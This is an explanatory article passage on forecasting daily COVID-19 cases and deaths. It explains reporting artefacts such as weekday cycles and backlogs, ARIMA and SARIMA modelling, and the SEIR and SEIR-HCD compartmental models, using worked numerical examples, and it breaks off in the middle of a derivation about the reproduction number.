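# Deep learning against ARIMA-type and compartmental models for forecasting daily COVID-19 cases and deaths

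## The forecasting problem and the daily counts

From early 2020, health authorities in most countries reported, usually daily, how many people had newly tested positive for COVID-19 and how many had died. Forecasting these counts means estimating the figures that authorities will publish on later days for one country, state or county. Researchers tried methods ranging from short statistical formulas to large neural networks, and papers comparing these methods disagree about which is the most accurate.

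COVID-19 forecasts were meant for hospitals, which have to allocate resources before patients arrive, and for policymakers weighing measures to slow the spread (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*). In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts from many teams, led a joint forecasting effort by universities, companies and government bodies.

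Much of this work uses one dataset, the *COVID-19 Data Repository*, which Johns Hopkins University's Center for Systems Science and Engineering maintained from January 2020 until 10 March 2023. The team gathered figures from national ministries, state and county health departments and sometimes news outlets. By July 2020, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*, it was collecting reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating its public dashboard every hour.

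The US figures that the Johns Hopkins team collected were running totals. Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) explain in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* that subtracting yesterday's cumulative total from today's gives the daily count. This is the number of cases that an authority reported that day, which may differ considerably from the number of people who fell ill or took a test that day. The Forecast Hub also scored its forecasts against the Johns Hopkins figures, so forecasters used the same reported numbers as input that were later used to judge their forecasts.

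### The models and the task

ARIMA-type models are statistical and require no knowledge of the disease. They extrapolate a series from its past values and past forecast errors, assuming that the linear relations between them will continue to hold.

Compartmental models divide a population into groups, such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed (hence the name SEIR), and calculate how fast people move from one group to the next. The forecaster adjusts the rates of movement until the output matches past counts, then runs the model forward.

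Deep learning uses neural networks, which contain many adjustable values. Training sets these values so that the network's output fits past data. The most relevant designs here are the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a series step by step and carries a learned memory from one step to the next, and the transformer, which weighs all parts of its input against one another.

Testing any of these models requires a cut-off date, called the forecast origin, which is the last day whose data the forecaster may use. Zhao and colleagues compared one model from each family in five US states, using counts up to 15 May 2021. For their one-week forecasts, they set the origin at 8 May, used the counts up to that day as training data, and held out the counts from 9 to 15 May as test data. The horizon is the number of days between the origin and the day being forecast, so a one-week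 forecast covers horizons of one to seven days. For their four-week forecasts, Zhao and colleagues moved the origin back to 17 April and held out 28 days.

The simplest forecast is the persistence baseline, which repeats the last observed value for every future day. Suppose a state reports 500 new cases on Saturday 8 May, 320 on Sunday and 460 on the following Saturday. Persistence forecasts 500 throughout, so its error is 180 cases at a horizon of one day and 40 at seven days. A rival model that forecasts 350 for Sunday and 400 for the second Saturday has errors of 30 and 60. The rival is more accurate than persistence at one day but not at seven, so a paper that reported only one horizon could favour either model. If a comparison omits the baseline, even the best of three elaborate models may be less accurate than persistence.

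### What makes the counts awkward

In the invented example, persistence is less accurate one day ahead than seven days ahead, because a Saturday count is a poor guide to a Sunday one. Real counts also vary by day of the week. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources with Anomaly Detection*, tested US series from 15 March to 25 July 2020 for a seven-day cycle. It was significant at the 5% level in the case counts of 37 states and the death counts of 39. Reported deaths typically dipped on Sundays and Mondays and peaked on Tuesdays or Wednesdays. Of more than 3,000 counties, only 701 showed the cycle for cases and 200 for deaths, probably because noise hides it when counts are small.

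The pattern is worldwide. In *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025) divided each day's count by the average of the seven days centred on it and compared the results by weekday across 200 countries in the Johns Hopkins data. Weekend under-reporting was the largest source of variation. In Israel, the dip came on Friday and Saturday, which is the weekend there. Some countries, such as Sudan, made up most of the shortfall on Monday, whereas Japan made it up over the working week.

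The weekly cycle in reported UK deaths came from reporting, not from the epidemic. Gallagher and colleagues compared official counts by date of report with counts by the date of death on the death certificate, and found a strong weekly cycle in the first but no statistically detectable cycle in the second. The source of the cycle in case counts is less certain, because people may also prefer to get tested on certain days. Since the cycle is regular whatever its source, a model with a built-in seven-day pattern can gain accuracy on raw daily counts without capturing anything about the spread of the virus.

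Other defects are irregular, and no model can learn them from the past. The summary statistics that Zhao and colleagues give for their states show how far apart an ordinary day and an extreme one can lie:

| Series, to 15 May 2021 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, daily cases | 1,828.5 | 3,529 | 8,380 | 62,168 |
| California, daily deaths | 47 | 85 | 160 | 1,086 |
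| Hawaii, daily cases | 14.25 | 69 | 119 | 483 |
| Hawaii, daily deaths | 0 | 0 | 2 | 59 |

Hawaii reported no deaths on at least half of all days, but it reported 59 on 26 January 2021. According to the Hawai‘i Department of Health's *Hawai‘i COVID-19 Daily News Digest January 26, 2021* (2021), a review of death records had found 59 unreported deaths from between August and December 2020, and the department added them all to that day's count. By a rough calculation from the published mean and variance, that single entry makes up about 12% of the deaths in the series and about 70% of its variance. The correction would therefore strongly influence a method that fits the series by minimising squared errors.

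Larger states had larger backlogs. Wang and colleagues note that New Jersey added 1,854 probable deaths to its total at once. In California, the state's disease monitoring system failed for at least 20 days in July and August 2020, leaving about 300,000 laboratory reports unprocessed, of which nearly 15,000 were positive (both figures are from KFF Health News' *California's Data Failures Stymie Efforts to Curb the Virus*). The positive reports amounted to more than four times the median daily case count. *State Officials Announce Latest COVID-19 Facts* (California Department of Public Health, 2020) reported on 12 August that the state had cleared the backlog since the previous Friday. Such a backlog makes an outbreak look milder than it is, then exaggerates it when the missing cases are added.

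If an authority lowers its cumulative total, subtracting the previous day's total can also give a negative number of new cases, which is impossible and breaks any method that takes logarithms. Gallagher and colleagues dropped such days, while Wang and colleagues replaced the counts with estimates from the surrounding data. Authorities also revised figures for earlier dates, so a series downloaded a year later may be cleaner than the one forecasters had at the time.

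The definition of a case also varied. In April 2020 the body representing US state epidemiologists issued guidance on reporting probable cases as well as laboratory-confirmed ones, and states that adopted it saw their totals jump. Some states did not say whether their figures mixed tests for the virus with antibody tests, which can reveal an infection long past. Gardner (2020), whose team ran the Johns Hopkins dashboard, listed both ambiguities among the reporting problems. More testing also finds more cases at the same level of infection. A model given only the counts cannot distinguish a wider definition or a testing drive from a real surge in infections.

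Even an accurate case count would lag behind infections. Jahja and colleagues put the typical lag between a person's first symptoms and the public report of the case at around 5 to 10 days, with some lags of 30 days or more, and infection comes before symptoms. Many infections are never counted. The delay helps forecasters because many of the people who will appear in next week's figures are already ill when the forecast is made. A one-week forecast of reported cases therefore depends partly on how fast reports come in, while a four-week forecast depends far more on infections that have yet to happen.

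There is also no single agreed record of daily counts to forecast. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Daily Number of Reported COVID-19 Cases in 191 Countries*, compared the Johns Hopkins daily counts with those of the World Health Organization (WHO) from 2020 to 2022. The average ratio between the two was within 10% of 1 in only 60 of the 191 countries. For Afghanistan on 31 March 2022, for example, Johns Hopkins recorded 264 new cases and the WHO 220, so a forecast that matched one count would miss the other by 44 cases. Error figures from papers that used different sources are therefore not strictly comparable. Liu and colleagues had no independent standard for judging which source was more accurate.

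### Averages and weekly totals

The usual remedy for the weekly cycle is a seven-day average, which in its simplest form replaces each count with the mean of that day's count and the previous six. Every window contains each day of the week once, so the cycle largely cancels out. When cases rise steadily, this average lags the raw series by three days, and Gallagher and colleagues warn that the lag can weaken governments' responses. Averaging also spreads a backlog over a week instead of removing it. Hawaii's 59 deaths on one day become a full week at more than eight deaths a day, in a state where the norm was about one.

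Wang and colleagues list other ways to remove the weekly cycle, such as subtracting the count from seven days earlier or fitting a separate adjustment for each day of the week. They also caution against cleaning the data too much. If a forecaster corrects a genuine outlier, the history looks smoother than it was and the forecast's uncertainty range is too narrow. The choice of treatment also changes the forecasting task, since averaged counts are easier to forecast than raw counts.

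Many official bodies went further and stopped reporting daily. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control announced in November 2020 that it would report weekly from December. Our World in Data (2020), which had relied on the agency's daily figures, switched to Johns Hopkins data to keep publishing every day. As the pandemic eased, some countries, including Sweden, released data less often or stopped altogether. The US Forecast Hub also used weekly totals as its target for cases, and *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly state-level cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams.

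A weekly total smooths out the weekday cycle and any delay of a day or two, and it spares health departments daily reporting that they may be unable to sustain through a long outbreak. It also loses less information than one might expect. In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 13 US states that had kept up mostly daily reporting until February 2022, added their counts into weeks, and used an algorithm to estimate the daily counts from the weekly totals. Forecasts from the reconstructed series were as good as forecasts from the real one. The study used branching process models, in which each case gives rise to a random number of further cases, so the finding may not apply to a neural network that needs many data points to train on.

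The move to weekly reporting also split the evidence, since many academic comparisons evaluate forecasts of daily counts while the Forecast Hub's large archive of case forecasts covers weekly totals. Readers can therefore conclude little from a claim that one family of models beats another until they know the target (cases or deaths, raw or averaged, daily or weekly, and in which place), the forecast horizon, the error measure and the rival model. The rival might be a well-tuned model from another family, a carelessly built one, or the persistence baseline.

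## How ARIMA-type models forecast daily counts

The persistence baseline is itself the simplest ARIMA-type model. It assumes that each day's count equals the previous day's count plus an unpredictable error:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the count on day $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise, an error that averages zero and is uncorrelated across days. The best guess for any future error is zero, so the forecast for every later day is the last observed count. More elaborate ARIMA-type models add terms for whatever pattern remains in the day-to-day changes.

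The name stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, and the notation ARIMA(p,d,q) gives the size of each part. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, writes the full model as

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

The symbol $y'_t$ is the count after $d$ rounds of differencing. The first round replaces each count with its change from the day before, and the second gives the change in that change, which shows whether a rise is speeding up. Differencing is meant to make the series stationary, so that its average level and spread stay the same over time. Case counts during a wave are far from stationary, but their daily changes may be nearly stationary. "Integrated" refers to reversing the differencing by adding the forecast changes back onto the last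 count. Since a daily count is already the difference between two cumulative totals, a model with $d=1$ for daily counts is the same as one with $d=2$ for cumulative totals.

The autoregressive coefficients $\phi$ weight the changes of the last $p$ days. With $d=1$ and one coefficient of 0.5, a rise of 100 cases today gives a forecast rise of 50 tomorrow and 25 the day after. A coefficient of −0.5 gives a fall of 50 and then a rise of 25, which fits counts from a health department that tends to over-report one day and under-report the next. The constant $c$ adds a steady drift. With $p=q=0$, $d=1$ and no constant, the model is ARIMA(0,1,0), which is the persistence equation.

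The moving-average coefficients $\theta$ weight the last $q$ forecast errors, which can reduce the effect of an outlier. For example, Hawaii reported 59 deaths on 26 January 2021, so persistence forecasts 59 for the next day. If an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with $\theta_1=-0.7$ had forecast 1 death for 26 January, it would subtract 0.7 times the error of 58 and forecast about 18 for the next day, still too high but much nearer the state's usual count. The moving-average term is unrelated to the seven-day average, despite its name.

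The same ARIMA(0,1,1) model is also simple exponential smoothing, a method that moves a running level $\ell$ part of the way towards each new count:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

The latest level is the forecast for all later days. If Hawaii's level was 1 and $\alpha=0.3$, the new level is again about 18, because $\theta_1=\alpha-1$. Smoothing with a trend corresponds to ARIMA(0,2,2), but versions that multiply the level by a weekday factor have no ARIMA equivalent. Another textbook chapter, also titled *ARIMA models*, notes that exponential smoothing regularly beat ARIMA in large forecasting competitions, although many smoothing methods are special cases of ARIMA.

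### Adding the seven-day cycle

To capture the weekly reporting cycle, an ordinary ARIMA model would need terms reaching back at least seven days, and so many coefficients. SARIMA, the seasonal version, adds terms that jump back a whole week at a time. Its equation uses the backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one day, so that $By_t=y_{t-1}$ and $B^7y_t=y_{t-7}$. Zhao and colleagues used this form for their five US states:

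$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^7)\,(1-B)^d\,(1-B^7)^D\,y_t = \theta(B)\,\Theta(B^7)\,\varepsilon_t$$

The autoregressive factors are $\phi(B)=1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p$ and $\Phi(B^7)=1-\Phi_1B^7-\dots-\Phi_PB^{7P}$. The moving-average factors $\theta(B)$ and $\Theta(B^7)$ have the same form, but with plus signs and orders $q$ and $Q$.

| Part of the equation | Effect on a case series |
|---|---|
| $(1-B)^d$ | Subtracts the previous day's value, $d$ times |
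| $(1-B^7)^D$ | Subtracts the value for the same weekday a week earlier, $D$ times |
| $\phi(B)$, order $p$ | Carries part of the last $p$ days' movements forward |
| $\Phi(B^7)$, order $P$ | Carries forward part of the movements on the same weekday in the last $P$ weeks |
| $\theta(B)$, order $q$ | Corrects for the last $q$ days' forecast errors |
| $\Theta(B^7)$, order $Q$ | Corrects for the errors on the same weekday in the last $Q$ weeks |

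Because the daily and weekly factors multiply, a model with $p=P=1$ also gives weight to the value eight days back, without needing another coefficient.

The invented state in the previous section reported 500 cases on a Saturday and 320 on the Sunday. Suppose it had reported 480 and 310 the weekend before. With $d=D=1$ and no other terms, the forecast is the last count plus the change between the same two weekdays a week earlier. For Sunday that is 500 + (310 − 480) = 330, an error of 10 cases, compared with 180 for persistence. With $D=1$ alone, the forecast is the previous Sunday's 310.

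Seasonal differencing also carries one-off irregularities into later forecasts. A model with only $D=1$ would have forecast another 59 deaths in Hawaii for 2 February, one week after the correction. A negative $\Theta_1$ reduces this effect, just as a negative $\theta_1$ reduces the spike's effect on the next day's forecast.

### Fitting the model to COVID-19 counts

Counts usually swing more when they are high. A 10% change is about 353 cases at California's median daily count and about 6,217 at its maximum, yet the equation assumes that errors have the same spread throughout. Zhao and colleagues therefore began with a Box–Cox transformation. For positive counts, the version that Hyndman and O'Hara-Wild provide for R, a statistical programming language, is

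$$w_t = \frac{y_t^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda} \quad (\lambda \neq 0), \qquad w_t = \log y_t \quad (\lambda = 0)$$

A $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the shape of the series unchanged, and lower values compress the peaks more. At $\lambda=0$, both Californian changes become about 0.095.

Zero has no logarithm, so forecasters usually add a constant to every value before taking logs, according to *Transformations and adjustments*. Eight of the ten series that Zhao and colleagues used contain zeros, but their paper does not describe doing this. The choice of constant matters when counts are small. If the forecaster adds 1, a rise from 0 to 2 deaths is as large on the log scale as a rise from 100 to 302. Adding 0.1 instead makes the first rise nearly three times as large and barely changes the second.

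Next, Zhao and colleagues differenced the case series twice and the death series once, then used the augmented Dickey–Fuller test to check the assumption that each series still needed differencing. They could reject that assumption at the 1% level for all ten series, because every test statistic was below −3.447. The statistic for California's deaths was closest to this threshold, at −3.576, while the one for Hawaii's cases was −12.023.

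Passing the test shows that the series has been differenced enough, but not that every round was necessary. Differencing a stationary series gives another stationary series, so the series would also pass after an unneeded extra round. That extra round does harm, because differencing white noise creates a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring days where there was none. OTexts advises taking as few differences as possible. When the seasonal pattern is strong, it recommends taking the seasonal difference first, since this may make an ordinary difference unnecessary.

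The forecaster must then choose the orders. Zhao and colleagues used a grid search, with 0 to 4 for each of $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$, 1 or 2 for $d$, and 0 to 2 for $D$. The full grid has 3,750 combinations, some of them extreme. With $d=2$ and $D=1$, for example, the long-run forecast on the transformed scale follows a quadratic trend, which OTexts considers particularly dangerous in forecasting. Zhao and colleagues compared settings by their accuracy on the held-out days. That measures how much the choice matters, but a forecaster working in real time cannot choose that way because those days are still in the future.

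A common criterion that uses only the training data is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1}$$

$L$ is the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under the fitted model), $K$ is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance, and $T$ is the number of observations. Lower values of the criterion are better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty for it. A model with all four orders at 4 has 17 parameters. With 200 days of data, one of the training lengths in Zhao and colleagues' study, its $\log L$ must be about 16 higher than that of a model with only $p=q=1$ for it to be preferred. The criterion cannot be used to choose $d$ or $D$, since differencing changes the data on which the likelihood is computed.

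Automatic software combines these steps. Perone (2021), in *Comparison of ARIMA, ETS, NNAR, TBATS and hybrid models*, applied R's automatic ARIMA function to the number of COVID-19 patients in Italian hospitals from 21 February to 13 October 2020. The function uses statistical tests to set the differencing orders, then changes the other orders in small steps until the AICc stops falling. For patients with mild symptoms, it selected $(p,d,q)=(1,2,3)$ and $(P,D,Q)=(0,0,1)$ with a seven-day period, which gives far fewer terms than the largest models in Zhao and colleagues' grid. For patients in intensive care, it selected the same orders except that $q$ was 2.

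Prajapati, Swaraj and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Traditional and Hybrid Time Series Models for Forecasting COVID-19 Cases*, used the older manual method to choose a model for counts from India. They differenced the data until it passed the Dickey–Fuller test, then picked the orders $p$ and $q$ from plots of the series' correlation with its own past. These plots help most when the model has only autoregressive or only moving-average terms. When it has both, the two patterns mix and the plots no longer show the orders.

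For a given set of orders, maximum likelihood finds the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. For ARIMA models, this is close to minimising the sum of squared one-day-ahead errors, so corrections like Hawaii's can distort the coefficients. Zhao and colleagues then checked plots of the residuals, the errors that remain after fitting. These should look like white noise. If each day's residual correlates with the one from seven days earlier, the model has missed part of the weekly cycle.

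The model forecasts one day at a time. For tomorrow, the forecaster puts the known counts and residuals into the equation and sets tomorrow's error to zero. To forecast the following day, the forecaster uses tomorrow's forecast in place of the missing count, and repeats this process to the end of the horizon.

The last step reverses the Box–Cox transformation, which for logs means taking the exponential. The result is usually the median of the possible outcomes, not their mean. To estimate the mean when logs were used, the documentation of fable, an R forecasting package from tidyverts, multiplies the forecast by about $1+\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the forecast error on the log scale. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, the mean is about 4.5% above the median. The difference can matter to a hospital that adds up daily forecasts to plan for a week, because a sum of medians tends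 to fall short of the expected total.

### Levelling off or carrying on

The number of times a series is differenced largely determines the shape of a long forecast. Suppose a state has just reported 1,000 cases, up roughly 10% from the day before, so that the logarithm of its count rose by 0.10. If daily log growth follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant, the logged counts follow an ARIMA(1,1,0) model.

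Each day's forecast growth is half that of the day before: 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. The forecast after $h$ days is therefore

$$\hat y_{T+h} = 1000 \times \exp\left[0.10\left(0.5 + 0.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^h\right)\right]$$

where $T$ is the forecast origin. The sum in round brackets approaches 1, so the forecast levels off near $1000 \times e^{0.10}$, or about 1,105 cases. Had log growth stayed at 0.10, the count would have reached about 2,014 after seven days.

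With a second difference ($d=2$), the forecast no longer levels off. If the model has no other terms, it forecasts that the latest change will repeat every day, which gives a straight line through the last two values. On the raw scale, the state's count rose by about 95 on the last day, so the forecast rises by about 95 each day. On the log scale, a straight line means the count itself grows exponentially.

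| Days ahead | Persistence | ARIMA(1,1,0) on logs | ARIMA(0,2,0) on raw counts | ARIMA(0,2,0) on logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,051 | 1,095 | 1,105 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,091 | 1,285 | 1,350 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 1,104 | 1,666 | 2,014 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 1,105 | 3,665 | 16,445 |

One day ahead, the four forecasts lie within about 10% of one another, but by day 28 the highest is more than 16 times the lowest. Zhao and colleagues' decision to difference cases twice therefore mattered much more in their four-week forecasts than in their one-week ones. Moving-average terms can base the slope on several recent changes instead of one, but the forecast path is still a straight line. A falling line on raw counts eventually goes below zero, which taking logs prevents. If the state's count were dropping by 95 a day, for example, the raw-count forecast would be negative by day 11.

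### Where the model breaks

Turning points cause the largest forecast errors. If the 1,000 cases were the peak of the wave and log growth switched at once to −0.10 a day, the count after seven days would be about 497. Persistence would be too high by about 500 cases, the ARIMA(1,1,0) model by 610, the straight line on raw counts by 1,170 and the straight line on logs by 1,520. Persistence, the most cautious forecast, has the smallest error here, but it would have had the largest if growth had continued.

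An ARIMA-type model that uses only past counts cannot detect a change in trend before it appears in those counts. Perone points out that such forecasts cannot properly account for new lockdown measures, which affect the counts only after the usual reporting lag. A forecaster can add outside variables such as mobility to the equation, but then has to forecast those variables too.

Changes in reporting cause a similar failure. A Box–Cox transformation handles errors that grow with the count, but not errors that grow because a state has changed its testing policy or started clearing backlogs. If a health department stops publishing at weekends, the seasonal terms keep forecasting the old weekly pattern until the data include enough new weeks.

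Sometimes the fitting fails. Zhao and colleagues found that maximum likelihood did not converge for some combinations in their grid, and they removed the affected results. Large models are prone to this because autoregressive and moving-average terms can nearly cancel out, leaving many sets of coefficients that fit about equally well. Functions that choose the orders automatically avoid some of these failures by rejecting models close to instability, but a forecaster who has fixed the orders in advance may have no forecast on a day when the fitting fails.

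Uncertainty ranges, or prediction intervals, depend even more on the past than the central forecast does. In the ARIMA(1,1,0) example, if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale, the 95% interval is about 864 to 1,279 cases on day one and 446 to 2,734 on day seven. The day-seven interval includes the 2,014 cases that unchanged growth would bring, so a continuing surge remains possible even though the central forecast is flat. By day 28 the upper limit is about 8,300, only half of what unchanged growth would produce.

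Even these wide ranges tend to be too narrow, according to OTexts. The standard calculation allows for random errors but treats the coefficients and orders as if they were known exactly. It also assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the future will follow the same patterns as the fitted past. Resampling the model's past residuals removes the need to assume a normal distribution, but it cannot reproduce the errors a new variant would cause if the training data contains nothing like one.

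The equation is also linear. On the log scale, growth of 10% always has twice the effect of growth of 5%, whether the epidemic is just starting or has already infected half the population. Prajapati and colleagues tried to make up for this by training a small neural network on the ARIMA model's residuals and adding its forecast to the ARIMA one. But the network still received only past values of the series. Neither part includes the number of people left to infect, which eventually slows an uncontrolled epidemic. By about day 73, the straight line on the log scale would forecast more daily new cases than Hawaii has residents.

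## How compartmental models forecast daily counts

A compartmental model keeps track of how many people are left to infect. In the SEIR version, $S$, $E$, $I$ and $R$ are the numbers of susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed people in a population of $N$. Exposed people have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on, while removed people have recovered or died. Four differential equations set the speed at which each group grows or shrinks:

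$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\sigma E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\sigma E-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

Each flow appears twice with opposite signs because people who leave one group enter the next. The flow $\beta SI/N$ is the number of new infections per day. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and the factor $S/N$ reduces that number as immunity builds up. The flow $\sigma E$ is the number of people who become infectious each day, after a latent period that averages $1/\sigma$ days. The flow $\gamma I$ is the number who stop being infectious each day, after an average of $1/\gamma$ days.

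Satwani and Mishra (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*, used a latent period of 4.5 days and an infectious period of 6 days for India, the United States, Italy and Japan. The following example applies those values, with $\beta=0.2$, to a hypothetical state of one million people, of whom 900,000 are susceptible, 4,500 exposed and 6,000 infectious. In one day, 0.2 × 0.9 × 6,000 = 1,080 people catch the virus, 4,500 / 4.5 = 1,000 exposed people become infectious, and 6,000 / 6 = 1,000 infectious people recover or die. The exposed group therefore grows by 80, which will raise the number of infectious people over the following days. The software repeats this calculation for each day of the forecast.

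The reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}=\beta S/(\gamma N)$, is the average number of people one infectious person infects, and is 1.08 in this state. When everyone is susceptible, it equals the basic reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}_0=\beta/\gamma$, which is 1.2 here. Infections eventually decline once $\mathcal{R}$ falls below 1. If $\mathcal{R}_0$ is 2 and behaviour does not change, $\mathcal{R}$ falls below 1 once half the population has caught the virus.

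Including an exposed group mainly slows the modelled epidemic. Heng and Althaus (2020), in *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves*, found that a latent period stretches the curve in time but barely changes its shape. With a latent period of 4.5 days and an infectious period of 6 days, the epidemic takes about 1.75 times as long to peak as it would without a latent period.

### From infections to confirmed cases

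The equations describe infections, most of which may never appear in official figures. Satwani and Mishra link the two with a reporting fraction $\rho$ and a reporting delay of $\ell$ days:

$$y_t \approx \rho\,\sigma E_{t-\ell}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\ell$ is 6, the 1,000 people who become infectious today in the invented state add 400 to the confirmed cases six days from now.

Satwani and Mishra fitted both the fraction and the delay to each country's counts. The fraction was 0.492 with a delay of 4 days for Italy, 0.416 with 6 days for the United States, 0.153 with 5 days for Japan and 0.040 with 7 days for India. They tried only delays of 3 to 7 days, so the best delay for India may be longer. They caution against treating the fractions as measurements of under-reporting, because they did not check them against independent evidence such as antibody surveys.

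The reporting fraction determines how quickly the model's susceptible population shrinks. In a country of ten million with one million confirmed cases, Italy's fraction implies about two million infections and leaves 80% of people susceptible. Japan's fraction implies about 6.5 million infections and leaves 35% susceptible. With the same $\beta$, the reproduction number would be 2.3 times as high with Italy's fraction as with Japan's.

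Because of the delay, the counts also miss recent infections. If people become infectious 4.5 days after infection and enter the counts six days later, today's count mostly reflects transmission about ten days ago. The model has to estimate transmission over those ten days before it can forecast future counts.

An SEIR curve is also smooth, with no weekday pattern, so Satwani and Mishra fitted their model to a seven-day average. A forecaster who wants raw daily counts has to add a weekday adjustment or accept the weekly reporting cycle as error.

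### Adding hospitals and deaths

Forecasting deaths requires a path from infection to death. SEIR-HCD, the model that Zhao and colleagues tested on five US states, adds hospitalised ($H$), critical ($C$) and dead ($D$) groups. They took it from Unlu, Léger and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemic analysis of COVID-19 Outbreak and Counter-Measures in France*, who fitted their model to daily deaths alone. With each group as a fraction of the population, the equations are:

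$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dS}{dt}&=-\frac{\mathcal{R}_0 IS}{t_{\text{inf}}}, &
\frac{dE}{dt}&=\frac{\mathcal{R}_0 IS}{t_{\text{inf}}}-\frac{E}{t_{\text{inc}}},\\
\frac{dI}{dt}&=\frac{E}{t_{\text{inc}}}-\frac{I}{t_{\text{inf}}}, &
\frac{dR}{dt}&=\frac{mI}{t_{\text{inf}}}+\frac{(1-c)H}{t_{\text{hosp}}},\\
\frac{dH}{dt}&=\frac{(1-m)I}{t_{\text{inf}}}+\frac{(1-f)C}{t_{\text{crt}}}-\frac{H}{t_{\text{hosp}}}, &
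\frac{dC}{dt}&=\frac{cH}{t_{\text{hosp}}}-\frac{C}{t_{\text{crt}}},\\
\frac{dD}{dt}&=\frac{fC}{t_{\text{crt}}}
\end{aligned}$$

A fraction $m$ of infected people recover without hospital treatment, and the rest are admitted. Of those in hospital, a fraction $c$ become critical and the others recover. A fraction $f$ of critical patients die, while the survivors go back to an ordinary ward. Zhao and colleagues searched for the best values of eight parameters:

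| Parameter | Meaning | Search space |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{R}_0$ | Basic reproduction number | 1.2, 3.6, 7.0 |
| $t_{\text{inc}}$ | Days from infection to becoming infectious | 4.0, 7.0, 14.0 |
| $t_{\text{inf}}$ | Days infectious | 2.9, 6.2, 10.1 |
| $t_{\text{hosp}}$ | Days in hospital before recovering or becoming critical | 4, 12 |
| $t_{\text{crt}}$ | Days in critical care | 5, 14 |
| $m$ | Fraction who avoid hospital | 0.7, 0.9 |
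| $c$ | Fraction of hospital patients who become critical | 0.1, 0.6 |
| $f$ | Fraction of critical patients who die | 0.3, 0.8 |

These ranges are so wide that the equations, which include patients who return to the ward, imply a risk of death per infection from 0.3% to 16%.

Zhao and colleagues started each simulation with a single infected person. An optimiser then adjusted the parameters to minimise the squared error between the logarithms of modelled and reported cumulative totals. They used a 21-day fitting period and gave more weight to days closer to the forecast. They calculated each daily forecast by subtracting the previous day's cumulative forecast from that day's.

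A close fit to cumulative totals is weak evidence that a model forecasts daily counts well. California had reported about 3.8 million cases by mid-May 2021, so 1% of its total was about 38,000 cases. A curve that starts the 21 days 1% too low and ends them 1% too high overstates the daily count by about 3,800 on average, which is more than the state's median daily count.

The constant $\mathcal{R}_0$ is a larger problem because, with fixed parameters and lasting immunity, the equations produce only one wave, whereas US states had several. Even at the lowest $\mathcal{R}_0$ of 1.2, daily infections start to fall only after roughly 15% of the population has caught the virus. In California that is nearly six million people, far more than the reported total, and none of the eight parameters is a reporting fraction that could explain the difference. A curve that matches California's total is therefore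 still rising, although the real counts had dropped far below their winter peak. Zhao and colleagues name the fixed transmission rate as a limitation of compartmental models, so their results for SEIR-HCD are weak evidence about versions in which transmission can change.

### Letting transmission change

The simplest remedy is to use different parameter values before and after a known event. For each region of France, *Fit of French COVID-19 hospital data with different evolutionary models* (Mamon, 2020) fitted one basic reproduction number before the national lockdown and another during it.

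Satwani and Mishra let the transmission rate change continuously. They modelled $\log\beta(t)$ as a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces that join at points called knots. Using the logarithm keeps $\beta$ positive. With a knot every 14 days over 920 days of training data, each country needed 67 values, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_{67}$. The fit minimised the squared error in the case counts plus a penalty on sharp bends:

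$$0.01\sum_k(\theta_{k+1}-2\theta_k+\theta_{k-1})^2$$

This much freedom lets the model follow several waves, but the spline only describes how transmission changed and cannot predict when a new variant or a lockdown will change it again. *The Ockham's razor applied to COVID-19 model fitting French data* (2020) describes the same difficulty with a much smaller model. That model needed only two parameters and two groups to reproduce the epidemic in 13 French regions, but any forecast depended on future values of a quantity that changed with lockdowns and people's habits.

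The forecaster therefore has to assume a future transmission rate. Satwani and Mishra held it at its last fitted value throughout a 223-day test, while some hybrid models predict it with a machine-learning component. Holding the rate constant is a persistence forecast of transmission. Cases can still rise or fall, but their growth rate changes only as people become immune. The last fitted value is also among the least certain, because many of the infections needed to estimate it have not yet been counted.

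### How the reproduction number shapes a forecast

A short calculation shows how much the assumed rate matters. If few people catch the virus during the forecast compared with the number still susceptible, $S/N$ stays almost constant. The exposed and infectious groups then settle into growth at the same daily rate $r$, both in proportion to $e^{rt}$. Substituting this into their equations gives the relation that Heng and Althaus state:

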